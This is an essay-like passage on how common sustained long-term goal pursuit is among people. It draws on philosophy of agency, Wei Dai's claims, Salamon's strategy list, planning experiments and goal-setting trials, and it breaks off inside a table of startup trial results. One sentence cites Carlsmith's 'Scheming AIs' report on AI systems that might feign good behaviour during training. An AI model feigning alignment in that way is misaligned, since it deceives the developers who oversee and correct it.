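# Sustained long-term agency in humans: how common it is, what prevents it, and how it compares with AI agents

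## What counts as pursuing a long-term goal

Long-horizon agency is the pursuit of a self-chosen goal over years by someone who chooses the means for their effect on that goal and revises them along the way. Someone who trains for a profession, builds up a company or campaigns to change a law may show it. The word "agency" comes from philosophy, where it means the capacity to act and the exercise of that capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, philosophers usually reserve the word for intentional action, the things a being does on purpose and typically for a reason. In a very broad sense, anything that affects something else has agency, including acid that corrodes metal.

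Acting on purpose is harder over ten years than over an afternoon. As Ferrero (2022) describes in *Agency and time*, people can imagine and care about things decades away but can act only in the present. A distant goal therefore takes many small steps, each taken at its own time with whatever resources are available then. The person has to work out those steps without knowing what the future holds. They also have to keep wanting the goal while their motives and outlook change, and Ferrero thinks such changes are very likely as time passes.

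Research on long-term agency is scattered across several fields. Economists have studied how people weigh later rewards against sooner ones, and psychologists have studied why people fail to do what they intend. People who test AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) now also speak of "time horizons". To say how common long-term agency is, we first need a way to distinguish it from things that resemble it.

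### Four conditions

A person shows long-horizon agency when all of these hold:

1. The goal is the person's own.
2. The goal lies years away.
3. The person chooses means for their expected effect on the goal.
4. Results change the plan.

Ownership is the hardest to define. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. Suppose a medical student wants to qualify because she fears her father's disappointment, but wishes that this fear did not move her. She does not "identify" with the motive, in Frankfurt's term, and the goal is hers only in a weak sense. Michael Bratman's account suits long pursuits better. It is based on a person's standing policies about which desires to count as reasons. These policies connect earlier decisions to later ones, and the person can still re-examine them. On either account, a goal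 suggested by a parent or teacher can be a person's own if they have since adopted it.

Alfred Mele, who defends a simpler theory of action, warns against concluding too much from cases like the medical student's. In his view, someone who disowns her motive still takes part in what she does, but in a defective way (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this view). That seems right, and it means that someone pursuing a borrowed goal still exercises agency, though a weaker form of it.

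Distance in time fits some goals better than others. Building a house ends when the house is finished. Walking has no such end point, since anyone who is walking has already walked. Ferrero adds activities such as close friendship, whose purpose the friends may keep reconsidering for as long as it lasts. "Be a good parent" has no completion date either, but it can still count as a long-term goal if the parent is aiming at something years off, such as a daughter who can manage her own affairs at twenty.

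Pursuing a long-term goal does not require a complete plan at the start. Bratman describes plans as partial, meaning that people settle on the end and then fill in the means as they go. A woman who has decided to become a surgeon, for example, can choose a hospital later. But a step she takes out of habit, or because it feels like the sort of thing surgeons do, counts as pursuing her goal only if she also takes it because she expects it to help.

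Plans need to be open to revision, but they also need stability, because a plan can't coordinate a person's life if she reopens it every week. Ferrero mentions computer models of planning, based on Bratman's theory, in which researchers can vary how readily an agent revises its intentions. The resulting agents range from stubborn through opportunistic to capricious. Over ten years, the stubborn agent would probably keep using a method that had stopped working, and the capricious one would never give a method time to work.

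Psychologists have a similar list. Bandura (2007), in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, gives human agency four core properties:

- intentionality, the forming of intentions that include plans for carrying them out
- forethought, the setting of goals and the anticipation of likely outcomes
- self-reactiveness, the regulation of one's own conduct by personal standards
- self-reflectiveness, the examination of one's own abilities, thinking and pursuits, with corrections where necessary

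By 2018 Bandura had cut his list of capacities to three because he had moved intentionality into the definition of agency itself (*Adolescents’ agency toward climate change*, 2025). Forethought corresponds to distance and the choice of means, and self-reflectiveness covers revision and part of ownership. But Bandura describes capacities of the human species, while the four conditions describe a particular pursuit, so a person can have all of his capacities without ever applying them to a goal ten years away. *Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010) lists tracking progress, testing methods and checking that a goal is really one's own among the things people do not do automatically.

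### Three people

Three invented cases make the conditions easier to judge.

A student goes to university at eighteen because everyone at her school does. For four years she works on whatever is due next, and she graduates. A saver joins a firm that enrols all new staff in its pension scheme unless they object. The firm deducts money from his pay every month for thirty years, and he never opens the scheme's letters. A founder wants villages to have a cheap way to test their drinking water. Over ten years she tries three test kits and drops two, changes her supplier and her price, and switches from selling to households to selling to clinics.

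| | Goal is the person's own | Goal lies years away | Chooses means for their effect | Results change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Doubtful | Yes | Only for the next deadline | Only for the next deadline |
| Saver | No, or only in hindsight | Yes | No | No |
| Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ferrero contrasts following a trail of breadcrumbs with building a house. Someone following the trail takes one step after another with no view of the whole, while a builder takes each step with the finished house in mind. The student is like the person following the trail, because her university has arranged the steps so that they lead to a degree without her having to think about how they fit together. She does learn from results, since she goes to the library earlier in the term after a poor mark in the previous one, but she looks no further ahead than the exam. She would meet all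 four conditions if she had gone to university to become a vet, picked her courses with that in view and changed them when her chemistry marks fell, even with the same deadlines and perhaps the same certificate.

The saver may end up better off than either of the others, but his employer chose both the goal and the means, and he wouldn't change what he does in response to news about the fund. At fifty he might say he is glad of the arrangement. That is a kind of endorsement, but it comes too late to have guided what he did. A colleague with an identical payslip could count as pursuing a long-term goal. Suppose she reads the terms, works out that the default contribution will give her enough to retire on, and leaves it alone. She has chosen a means by keeping the default, and if she would raise the contribution if it were no longer enough, she also meets the other conditions. We therefore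 can't tell how many people pursue goals over years by counting degrees or pension pots, because the student and the would-be vet look the same in the records, as do the saver and his colleague.

The founder meets every condition, but only under a certain description of her goal. Suppose that in the sixth year she gives up on water and sells software to advertisers because it pays. If her goal was a profitable company, she has only changed her means, but if it was clean water, she has abandoned it and pursued it for only six of her ten years. Success isn't a condition, so she would be just as good an example if her company failed in its tenth year.

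### Three kinds of horizon

People use "horizon" and "long-term" for at least three quantities, and a figure for one can easily turn up in an argument about another.

- Planning horizon is how far ahead a person looks when deciding. A couple who choose a flat for the school their baby will enter in eleven years have a planning horizon of eleven years.
- Goal duration is how long a person in fact keeps pursuing a goal. A man who takes up the cello at thirty and gives it up at forty-two has a goal duration of twelve years.
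- The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. An agent that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

A person's planning horizon can be shorter or longer than the goal's duration. The cellist may decide each spring whether to pay for one more year of lessons, so he plans one year ahead but continues for twelve. Someone who draws up a ten-year plan on New Year's Day and drops it in February has pursued it for less than two months. The student plans perhaps two weeks ahead during a four-year degree.

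METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a 50% time horizon, which differs from planning horizon and goal duration more than its name suggests. Unlike them, it includes a success rate. It also counts hours of work rather than calendar time, and those hours are what a skilled human would need, however long the agent itself takes. A novelist who writes for one hour every Sunday for ten years works about 520 hours, or thirteen forty-hour weeks. An AI agent that could do thirteen weeks' worth of skilled work on instruction would not thereby have kept a goal for ten years. The novelist's ten years of writing are also little evidence of whether she could finish a hard thirteen-week task.

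### Goals, intentions and feedback

A goal is a result to be reached, so it also differs from a resolution to do something, which may be a way of reaching that result. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, separate goal intentions, such as intending to get fit, from behavioural intentions, such as intending to exercise at least five times a week.

A person can carry out a behavioural intention and still miss the goal, for instance by walking five times a week for a year but too gently to get fit. A runner whose knee swells can drop her running schedule, take up swimming and get fit anyway. The goal gives her a reason to switch; if she had only the schedule in mind, she could only keep to it or give up. Conner and Norman point out that the correlational studies behind the main reviews in their field deal almost exclusively with behavioural intentions. Such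 studies can show whether people did what they intended, but not whether doing it brought them closer to what they wanted.

To find that out, the runner needs a feedback loop in which she acts, observes the result, and adjusts her next action. The loop takes seconds when she is adjusting a shower tap and weeks when she is improving her fitness. If her real goal is to be healthy at seventy, it takes decades, and by then there is little she can still change.

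When feedback on a long-term goal is delayed, people can use a proxy measure, an early, observable quantity that stands in for the distant result. An athlete might track her resting pulse or her time over a set distance. A founder who sells kits to clinics can watch how many order more within three months. A proxy gives faster feedback, but it can improve while the thing it stands for does not. A dieter who watches only his weight may be pleased to see it fall when he is losing muscle.

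To pursue a long-term goal, then, a person has to choose means that work, value the later reward enough to give something up for it now, act, observe the results, and decide whether to continue. Those who continue repeat the process. Failure at any step is enough to end the pursuit or leave the person busy with something that no longer serves the goal. The founder could pick a kit that no clinic can use, and patience would not fix that. She could take a salaried job because it pays this month, mean to telephone the clinics and never do it, or fail to learn that her kits are sitting in cupboards. She could also quit after one bad quarter. Bandura would add that every step depends on the belief that one's actions can have an effect, since without it people have little incentive to act or to persevere when things get hard.

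Some made-up numbers show how quickly the losses could mount. If each of the five links held for 80% of people, independently of the others, about 33% would get through the first round (0.8^5). If those people then had a 90% chance each year of carrying on, about 35% of them, or 11% of the original group, would still be going after ten years. The links are surely not independent. A well-organised person probably does better at several of them at once, which would raise the final share.

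### A matter of degree

None of these conditions has a natural cut-off. Even for distance, someone has to decide how many years are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range from "minimal agency", which may not require anything like beliefs or desires, to what Bratman calls "full-blown agency". In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a spectrum of goal-directedness. It runs from brittle rules of thumb that stop serving the apparent goal when circumstances shift a little, to behaviour that adapts and keeps serving the goal. He suspects that humans are "somewhere in the middle". They can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, often decently at the first attempt, but they can also act without deciding to, such as by taking a cookie as they walk past a jar.

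Habit can sometimes serve a goal better than deliberation. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader with well-trained instincts, who will often do better than one who reasons out every trade, although the same instincts would fail in another market. A person acting from habit therefore still counts as choosing means to a goal if they keep the habit for the sake of that goal and would drop it if it stopped helping.

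Any estimate of how common long-horizon agency is therefore depends on the definition. All three invented people pass if they only have to be still on the same course after four years. If the goal must also be the person's own, the founder passes, but the other two pass only on a generous reading. If all four conditions must hold, only the founder passes. Even she might fail if she had to test means against ends in most of her life, not just in her company. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, claims that approximately no one shows such agency. That is plainly false if four years on the same course is enough, but it becomes much easier to defend under the strictest definition.

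## How many people pursue goals over years

On the discussion site LessWrong, Wei Dai made the strongest claim about how rare long-horizon agency is. He later said that he had meant to include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and rationalists, who study how to reason better and many of whom write on LessWrong. Readers might have assumed that he was exempting these two communities because their members talk a great deal about the far future.

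He supported the claim with examples and gave no count. They concern philosophers and one prominent writer on AI.

### The philosophers

Dai complains that philosophers do not bother to think about how AI may change the way people do philosophy, for better or worse. He thinks even those within effective altruism hardly discussed it until very recently, and still discuss it too little. He describes a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments and counterarguments that grows exponentially. AI systems could help people explore the tree, but they might pick poor branches or produce more literature than anyone could read in time. Many people would then be tempted to let the AI systems draw the conclusions.

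Dai has also tried to recruit philosophers to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. He published a list of alignment problems that philosophers might help with. Six years later, a few had told him that the list was useful or that they would think about working on some of the problems, but he knew of nothing concrete that had come of it. Amanda Askell was the only philosopher he could name who worked on alignment or closely with alignment researchers. Will MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith had done related work, he said, but as far as he knew neither worked on alignment anywhere near full time.

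If Dai is right about the numbers, a profession has neglected a subject that he considers urgent. That is some evidence about how professions respond to distant problems, but little evidence about how many philosophers pursue long-term goals. A philosopher who spends fifteen years on a theory of perception, dropping arguments that fail and learning some neuroscience when she needs it, meets all four conditions even if she never thinks about AI. Dai would say that she has chosen the wrong subject, and perhaps she has, but the goal only has to be her own.

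Philosophers who care about AI may also have decided that the work would achieve little. One of them told Dai that people in the field had little interest in it and probably wouldn't use it unless the author worked hard to meet the right people and persuade them to take it seriously. Dai replied that this made sense. A philosopher who stays away for that reason is choosing what to do by its expected effect, which long-horizon agency requires. Dai asks whether the cause is cultural or structural, and says he finds it hard to tell as an outsider to academic philosophy.

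Dai's own conduct is an awkward case for his claim. When he wrote the list, he still hoped that a significant fraction of philosophers would take up the problems as powerful AI came closer. They didn't, so he changed his advice. He now wants philosophers to start by making the problems understandable to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, and not necessarily to try to solve them directly. He kept the goal for six years and revised the means after seeing a poor result. One person doesn't refute "approximately no one", but his example does show that a person can meet the standard.

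### The writer on AI

Dai's other example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, who in Dai's view made serious strategic mistakes earlier in his career. For years Yudkowsky and MIRI, the institute he co-founded, planned to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one, which Dai has elsewhere described as the main mistake. Dai says he warned at the time that the plan was very unlikely to succeed and would probably backfire. He thinks it helped to inspire the founding of DeepMind and, through it, today's race between AI companies.

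Whether this was a mistake is disputed, since some people in the same discussions still defend trying to build a safe AI first, alongside efforts to ban unsafe ones. But even if Dai is right that it was, Yudkowsky had a goal of his own, many years away, and chose a means because he expected it to work. By Dai's account, he is now trying hard to turn people away from that means. This looks like long-term agency with a bad strategy that he corrected late. To count it as an absence of agency, we would have to add a fifth condition, that the person's strategy is good.

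I think this is close to what Dai means, and it makes his claim easier to believe.

By "strategy" Dai especially means grand strategy, the choice of aims and plans at the highest level, as opposed to the operational strategy for accomplishing concrete tasks. The founder with her water tests is good at the operational kind. She might never have asked whether water testing was the best use of her ten years, and by Dai's standard that would count against her. Far fewer people would pass a test of grand strategy than would meet the four conditions. But even a very low pass rate today would not show that people are incapable of grand strategy. One person who replied to Dai agreed that people plan badly, but attributed much of this to how little time they spend planning.

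A strict test could also miss people who pursue distant goals by following general rules. Someone who wants her grandchildren to live in a free country may defend free speech and fair elections all her life without predicting what either will lead to. If she follows these rules because she trusts them more than her own predictions, she has still chosen them for their effect. Dai worries that a person following such rules needs some explicit principle for adjusting them when circumstances change. In terms of the four conditions, he doubts that results would change her plan.

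### What a count would have to record

Dai drew his examples from people whose work he follows, and he picked failures. To turn "approximately no one" into a percentage, researchers would need a sample of ordinary people and a rule, fixed in advance, for who counts as having long-term agency. There are several easier measures, each of which covers a different part of long-horizon agency.

| Measure | Goal is the person's own | Goal lies years away | Chooses means for their effect | Results change the plan |
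|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated planning horizon | Unknown | Only as a stated outlook | Unknown | Unknown |
| Worked-out retirement plan | Often | Yes, for younger workers | Yes | Only if researchers ask again |
| New Year's resolution kept for a year | Usually | Not necessarily | Unknown | A change may count as failure |
| Online course finished | Usually | Rarely | Unknown | Unknown |
| Doctorate finished | Mixed | Yes | Partly | Partly |
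| Weight loss kept off for years | Usually | Yes | Unknown | Likely, but unrecorded |

The least demanding measure is a survey question about how far ahead people look when they plan their saving and spending. People can answer "more than ten years" without committing to anything. The question can also miss people who pursue long-term goals, such as a trainee doctor with no money to spare who budgets month by month while working towards a post she will reach in eight years.

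Surveys can measure long-term planning for retirement by asking people whether they have tried to work out how much they will need, whether they then made a plan, and whether they have kept to it. The share who say yes should fall with each question. A pension balance is a poorer measure, because people can build one up without planning for retirement.

Resolutions are usually a person's own idea, but a year is short, and researchers typically have to rely on what people report. People also drop out of follow-up. Suppose that 1,000 people make resolutions, 500 answer a survey a year later, and 300 of those report success. The success rate is 60% among those who answered. Among all who started, it could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who fell silent had failed, to 80%, if they had all succeeded. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section.)

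Completion rates for courses depend heavily on whom researchers count as having started. Someone can enrol in a free online course for a single lecture and leave satisfied after watching it. Counting only people who meant to finish would give a fairer rate, but most of these courses are so short that the rate would still be weak evidence about goals that take years.

Doctoral completion rates are an imperfect measure of long-term agency. A doctorate takes years and most people start one deliberately, but the university sets many of the steps, as it did for the student who worked from deadline to deadline, and some candidates enrol mainly because they don't know what else to do. A completion rate also counts people as failures if they leave for work that serves their goal better. Researchers have to wait a long time for results, because after six years many candidates may have neither finished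 nor left.

Weight loss is a useful measure because researchers can check the result with a scale, and keeping weight off for five years gives a person many chances to notice what works and adjust. But a weight measurement doesn't show whether someone changed her diet or lost weight through illness. The success rate also depends on how much weight people must lose, and how long they must keep it off, to count as successful.

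### From one goal to a whole life

The completion measures all follow one goal at a time, whereas Dai's claim is about people. Someone who abandons a diet in March may be in the seventh year of building a business. If each person made five serious attempts at a long-term goal during adulthood, each with an independent 10% chance of success, about 41% of people would succeed at least once (1 − 0.9^5). Long-term pursuit could therefore be fairly common over a lifetime even if completion rates are low. However, completion rates leave out everyone who never starts.

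We also can't find the share of people who meet all four conditions by measuring each condition separately. Suppose that in one population 90% have a goal of their own, 70% have one that lies years away, 50% choose means for their effect and 40% revise their plans in response to results. The share who do all four can't exceed 40%, the smallest figure. It could be zero, because the 40% who revise their plans might all be among the 50% who don't choose means for their effect. Such figures would be consistent with both Dai's claim and the claim that two in five people show long-horizon agency.

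Only a study that checks all four conditions in the same people could settle this disagreement. Researchers could ask a representative sample of people what their most important long-term goals are, why they hold them, and how their current activities are supposed to help. They could then ask each person every year for ten years what had happened and what they had changed as a result. If Dai is right, hardly anyone would meet all four conditions, even among those who finished what they started.

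## Choosing means that work, and whether it can be taught

A person can pursue a goal for ten years using methods that work badly. Anna Salamon argued in *Humans are not automatically strategic* that people usually pursue goals this way. She was replying to a post about a man who wants only to become the best comedian ever and prepares by watching re-runs of an old *Garfield* cartoon. Its writer wondered why otherwise smart people spend their time like this when they have far better options.

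### Failing by default

Salamon answered with another question: why would a randomly chosen eight-year-old fail a calculus test? We needn't suppose that he is afraid of success. Most of the answers he could write are wrong, and nothing guides him to the right ones. Her argument about adults has the same form:

1. For a given goal, most of the things a person could do are extremely ineffective.
2. People will therefore find the effective ones only if something steers them there.
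3. Neither evolution nor culture has steered people strongly enough towards the narrow range of behaviour that would work.
4. So most people, most of the time, pursue their goals by much worse routes than they could find if they tried.

She offers this as a guess. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is truer of some goals than of others. An eighteen-year-old who has taken a calculus course may well pass the test, because a school has given him the guidance that the eight-year-old lacked. Apprenticeships, recipes and medical schools provide similar guidance for other goals. The argument is therefore strongest for goals where no such guidance exists. The founder with her water tests could learn bookkeeping at an evening class, but no class could tell her whether to sell to households or to clinics.

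Some of Salamon's examples are harder to excuse because a better route would be easy to find. She says that many people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and that others type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor.

Her full list of things that people do not do automatically has eight items. Suppose a woman wants to be earning her living from stand-up comedy in five years' time. If she did all eight, she would:

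- (a) ask what she is trying to achieve, and decide that she wants a living from live shows and doesn't mind about fame
- (b) ask how she could tell whether she was getting there, and count her paid bookings each month
- (c) become curious about anything that would help, such as how clubs choose their acts
- (d) gather that information, by asking working comedians how they got their first paid sets and by noting which of her own jokes have worked
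- (e) test many methods, including ones she isn't used to, such as writing with a partner, and keep track of the results
- (f) put most of her remaining effort into whatever has worked best
- (g) check that she really wants this, and settle in advance how long she will live on her savings so that the question doesn't wear her down every week
- (h) use her surroundings and her friends to keep going, for instance by booking a slot every Tuesday and meeting other comedians who expect to hear new material

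According to Salamon, people mostly act from habit, impulse or convenience, or they remember the goal and pick something that feels associated with it. For example, someone who wants to become a comedian might watch cartoons because they feel associated with comedy.

Salamon guesses that about 5% of the population has enough abstract reasoning skill to understand that these habits would be useful, once someone has pointed them out. She gives no data, and the figure looks low, since most people could probably see why a beginner should ask working comedians for advice. It is also an estimate of how many people could understand the habits, not of how many plan well. She thinks acting on the habits is much harder than understanding them, because the systems that motivate behaviour are worse at abstract reasoning than the verbal ones. For example, working out that the glass floor of a tall building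 is safe doesn't automatically change how she reacts to it.

Chris Lakin, who extended her list in 2026 to people trying to improve their own mental and emotional states, has another explanation. He asks why someone who says they want to get fit sticks to activities chosen for fun and company. His best guess is that such people are not aiming at results. If he is right, they may be choosing means quite well, but for a goal other than the one they state. We could test the two explanations by showing people a method that works better and takes no more effort. If Salamon is right, many should take it up, at least with some help in changing their habits. People who really come for the company would keep doing their current activities.

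### The cost of looking ahead

Even someone with all eight habits couldn't compare every possible plan. If a person has b options at each step and the plan has d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. Five options and ten steps give 5^10, or about 9.8 million sequences. Checking one per second would take 113 days without sleep. Two more steps would bring the number to 244 million. These counts assume that the person knows what each option will lead to. If each option could turn out in two ways, there would be 10 billion paths through the ten steps.

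People can make the search smaller by pruning, which means dropping an option without looking at what follows from it. Someone who drops three of the five options at each of ten steps has only 2^10, or 1,024, sequences left. But one of the dropped options may have led to the best result.

Subgoals also help. Suppose the comedian decides that she first needs a reliable twenty-minute set, and that this will take five of her ten steps. She can plan those five steps, then plan the other five from there. Each half has 5^5 possible sequences, so she has 6,250 to consider instead of 9.8 million. But this doesn't help if she chose the wrong subgoal, for example if clubs in her city only want five-minute sets.

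Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied pruning with a game small enough that they could calculate the best answer. Players pressed one of two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, and each move won or lost them a certain amount. To get the highest total, they had to plan two to eight moves ahead, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. Some moves carried a large loss, but the best route sometimes included one because it led to a bigger gain.

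Players tended to stop evaluating a route as soon as they came to the large loss. This did no harm to a group whose large loss was 140, because an equally good route always avoided it. The groups whose large losses were 100 and 70 did worse because of it, but they kept doing it. Players could accept the loss in a three-move problem, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. A statistical model based on the assumption that players looked to the end of every route matched 77% of their choices. The model matched 91% when the researchers added a chance of stopping early, with a separate rate for large losses, and a learned attraction to boxes that had usually turned out well.

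If people think about their lives this way, someone considering a career change may never look past the year without an income. But this is a large extrapolation from a task with six boxes on a screen.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a harder game to test whether people learn to look further ahead. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model explores promising lines first, prunes poor ones and sometimes overlooks things, as people do. They used the fitted model to estimate planning depth, roughly how many moves ahead a player thinks.

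Thirty people played five sessions against a computer, and by the end they planned about one move deeper. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a phone app.

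In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Those with more time looked further ahead but played no better. Judging by the model, this may be because they also overlooked more.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates the study to an old debate about whether experts mostly recognise patterns or mostly search ahead. The results are consistent with both. Players in the laboratory got no better at judging a position at a glance, but the app users did, perhaps because they started out worse at it.

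The model fitted best with a depth of four to six moves, including the opponent's, and the later moves were only loosely planned. Planning depth is the number of steps, however long each one takes. A medical student's plan to qualify, specialise and open a practice has three steps but covers fifteen years. People can look far ahead if they plan in large steps, although they will have to work out the many smaller steps within each one later. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life.

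### Planning as something people copy

Both experiments treat planning as a search through possible futures. Elias Schmied, in an essay on what he calls social agency, doubts that people do this when they pursue long-term goals. He thinks "planning" is a collection of separate behaviours that people pick up from those around them. In his view, people ultimately adopt these behaviours because others approve of them or because they suit the sort of person they want to be, not because they have found that the behaviours work. The student who went to university because everyone at her school did would be a typical case.

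His main reason is the delay between an action and its result. When someone orders a cake a week in advance, the pleasure of eating it comes so long after the order that Schmied doesn't see how the brain could learn to connect the two. The result of a career choice may take decades. If people can't learn such behaviour from its results, he argues, they must get it from somewhere else, most obviously from other people.

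Schmied thinks people look so goal-directed because culture has selected their behaviour for them. Over thousands of years, people who behaved in ways that happened to serve their goals did better and gained status, and others copied them. In Silicon Valley today, someone who wants to be admired as a founder has to work hard, ask for help and tell a story about what they are trying to build. He is more optimistic than Salamon, who thinks no cultural force has been strong enough to do this. They could both be right if culture has produced behaviour that roughly suits common goals but is far from the best available.

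Schmied says he knows very little about the relevant fields, and much of his evidence comes from watching his own thoughts. His readers raised stronger objections. One pointed out that if he were locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire, he would get better at the game with nobody to copy. Schmied agreed that people can learn alone when the feedback loop is tight, but he thinks learning alone is intractable otherwise.

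Another reader described planning a move to the UK. He worked out which visa suited him and when he would need it, and asked his supervisor whether he could graduate on a particular day to make the dates fit. He read about earlier applications on Reddit to estimate his chances. He thought officials marked applications against a fixed list of criteria, so he wrote his with such a list in mind. Schmied replied that the reader must have picked up these habits at some point because he wanted to be diligent and good at getting things done, and that he had heard somewhere that people need visas and remembered it because it mattered to him socially.

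That may explain how he acquired the parts, but not how he put them together, since he had probably never seen anyone arrange a graduation date around a visa. If people can combine borrowed pieces into a new plan and check whether it would work, they have something close to the general ability that Schmied denies. A third reader suggested a mixture, which seems more plausible. A chess beginner hears from others that they should look several moves ahead, then finds out by playing which ways of doing so work.

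Schmied says that very abstract ideas like his usually can't be strictly falsified, but some parts of this one could be tested. The box game and the board game already count against the strongest version, because people searched ahead in games that were new to them. Schmied can answer that players saw the results of their moves quickly, as in solitaire. A better test would give people an unfamiliar task in which their actions produce no results for months and they have nobody to imitate. If they have a general ability to plan, they should do better than chance from the start.

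Researchers could also teach people to plan in one area, such as running a business, and see whether they then plan better in another, such as saving for old age. The improvement should carry over at least partly if planning is a general ability, but not if it is a collection of separate habits. Or researchers could let people copy a successful person's plan and then change the conditions so that one step becomes useless. People who understood the plan would drop that step, while those who had copied it without understanding it would probably keep it, particularly if the person they copied was admired.

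### How long it will take

Whether people search or copy, they tend to underestimate how long a plan will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun before. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

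Large projects overrun too, although not always for the same reason. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Railways cost 45% more than estimated on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The researchers concluded that honest mistakes couldn't explain the pattern and that promoters had understated the costs to get their projects approved. A promoter who does this may be choosing effective means to a goal that taxpayers don't share, so the overruns are poor evidence of how well people can plan. The thesis students are better evidence, since they had little to gain by misleading anyone.

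The usual remedy is to forecast from similar past cases. Suppose the founder expects a new test kit to be ready in six months, but the last ten kits from comparable firms took between eight and twenty months, and half took more than thirteen. She should start from thirteen months and adjust only if she has good reason to think her kit is different. Even a detailed plan leaves out the problems she hasn't thought of, while the other firms' times include the delays caused by problems they didn't foresee.

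This is close to Salamon's advice to ask how people commonly achieve a goal. Lakin goes further and suggests copying the most successful plans of people like oneself. That can mislead, because people who did the same things and failed are harder to find. If forty comedians leave their jobs to write full time and two become famous, both will say that leaving was essential. To know whether leaving helped, a beginner would need to hear from the other thirty-eight, and from comedians who kept their jobs.

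### Teaching people to choose better

Salamon thinks that people can train themselves to be much more strategic. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops that teach such habits. The organisation later compared participants' survey answers from before a workshop with their answers about a year later, and reported improvements, including in well-being. But the study had no control group, and people who sign up for a workshop may be about to change their lives anyway. Researchers have run randomised trials, which avoid this problem, with students and with founders.

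The most encouraging result with students comes from the smallest study. For *Setting, Elaborating, and Reflecting on Personal Goals Improves Academic Performance* (2010), Morisano, Hirsh and colleagues recruited 85 students at McGill University in Montreal who were struggling with their courses. They randomly assigned 45 to an eight-step online exercise, lasting about two and a half hours, in which the students set personal goals and worked out detailed strategies for reaching them. The other 40 filled in questionnaires, wrote about past experiences and took a career-interest test.

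In the following semester, the goal-setting group's average grade rose from 2.25 to 2.91, on a scale where 3.0 is a B, while the control group's rose from 2.26 to 2.46. The two groups finished half a standard deviation apart, a very large difference for an afternoon's writing. Eight students in the control group fell below a full course load, compared with none in the goal-setting group.

*Goal Setting, Academic Reminders, and College Success* (Dobronyi, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2019) tested a similar exercise on about 1,400 students at a suburban campus of the University of Toronto. Jordan Peterson, one of Morisano's co-authors, provided the materials. Some students did the full two-hour exercise, and others got a shorter version and a text on the idea that people can improve their abilities through effort. The researchers offered half of each group regular reminders by email and text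 message, some of which mentioned the student's own goals.

None of this had a detectable effect on grades, credits or whether students came back for a second year. In the first year, students who did either exercise scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than the control group, well within the margin of error. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of one point, or 7% of a standard deviation, so it would almost certainly have detected an effect like the one at McGill.

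The trials did differ. Morisano and colleagues recruited students who said they were struggling and paid them for their time. The Toronto students did the exercise for 2% of their mark in an economics course, and their version added questions about their future social and family lives. But Dobronyi and colleagues looked separately at students who had arrived with the lowest school grades and found no effect on them either. The exercise might still help people who seek help, but the evidence for that comes from 85 students. The evidence that it does little for students in general is much stronger.

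Schippers, Morisano and colleagues (2019) again linked writing about personal goals to better academic performance. They credited the process of writing, how specific students' strategies were, and how fully students took part. But students who take a voluntary exercise seriously may also take their exams seriously, so the effects of specific strategies and full participation are hard to separate from diligence.

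*Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, by Clark, Gill and colleagues, reports better results with a much narrower goal. They ran two field experiments with almost 4,000 students in total. In one, students set a target for how many online practice exams to complete, which led them to complete more and do better in the course. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in finding the right means, because the researchers had already found one and the students only had to decide how many exams to do. The experiment shows that a goal can get people to work harder at something useful, but it tells us little about whether they can learn to find useful things to do.

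### Founders who test their ideas

The trials with founders come closer to what Salamon had in mind. In the first, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (2020), researchers gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions and followed them for about a year. They then ran three more trials. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) analysed all four, covering 759 firms, in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*.

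The treatment and control groups learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and experiments, from the same instructors. Control founders could use them however they liked. The treatment groups learned to use them as a scientist would, which meant they had to set out a theory of why customers would value their business, derive hypotheses from it, test these and change their minds if the results were bad. One founder who sold electronics believed that customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and left the others as they were. The relabelled cards sold much better.

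The table shows how the training affected whether founders dropped their projects and how much revenue they earned. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Change in share dropping the project | Change in revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = 0.65) | +€10,799 (p = 0.13) |
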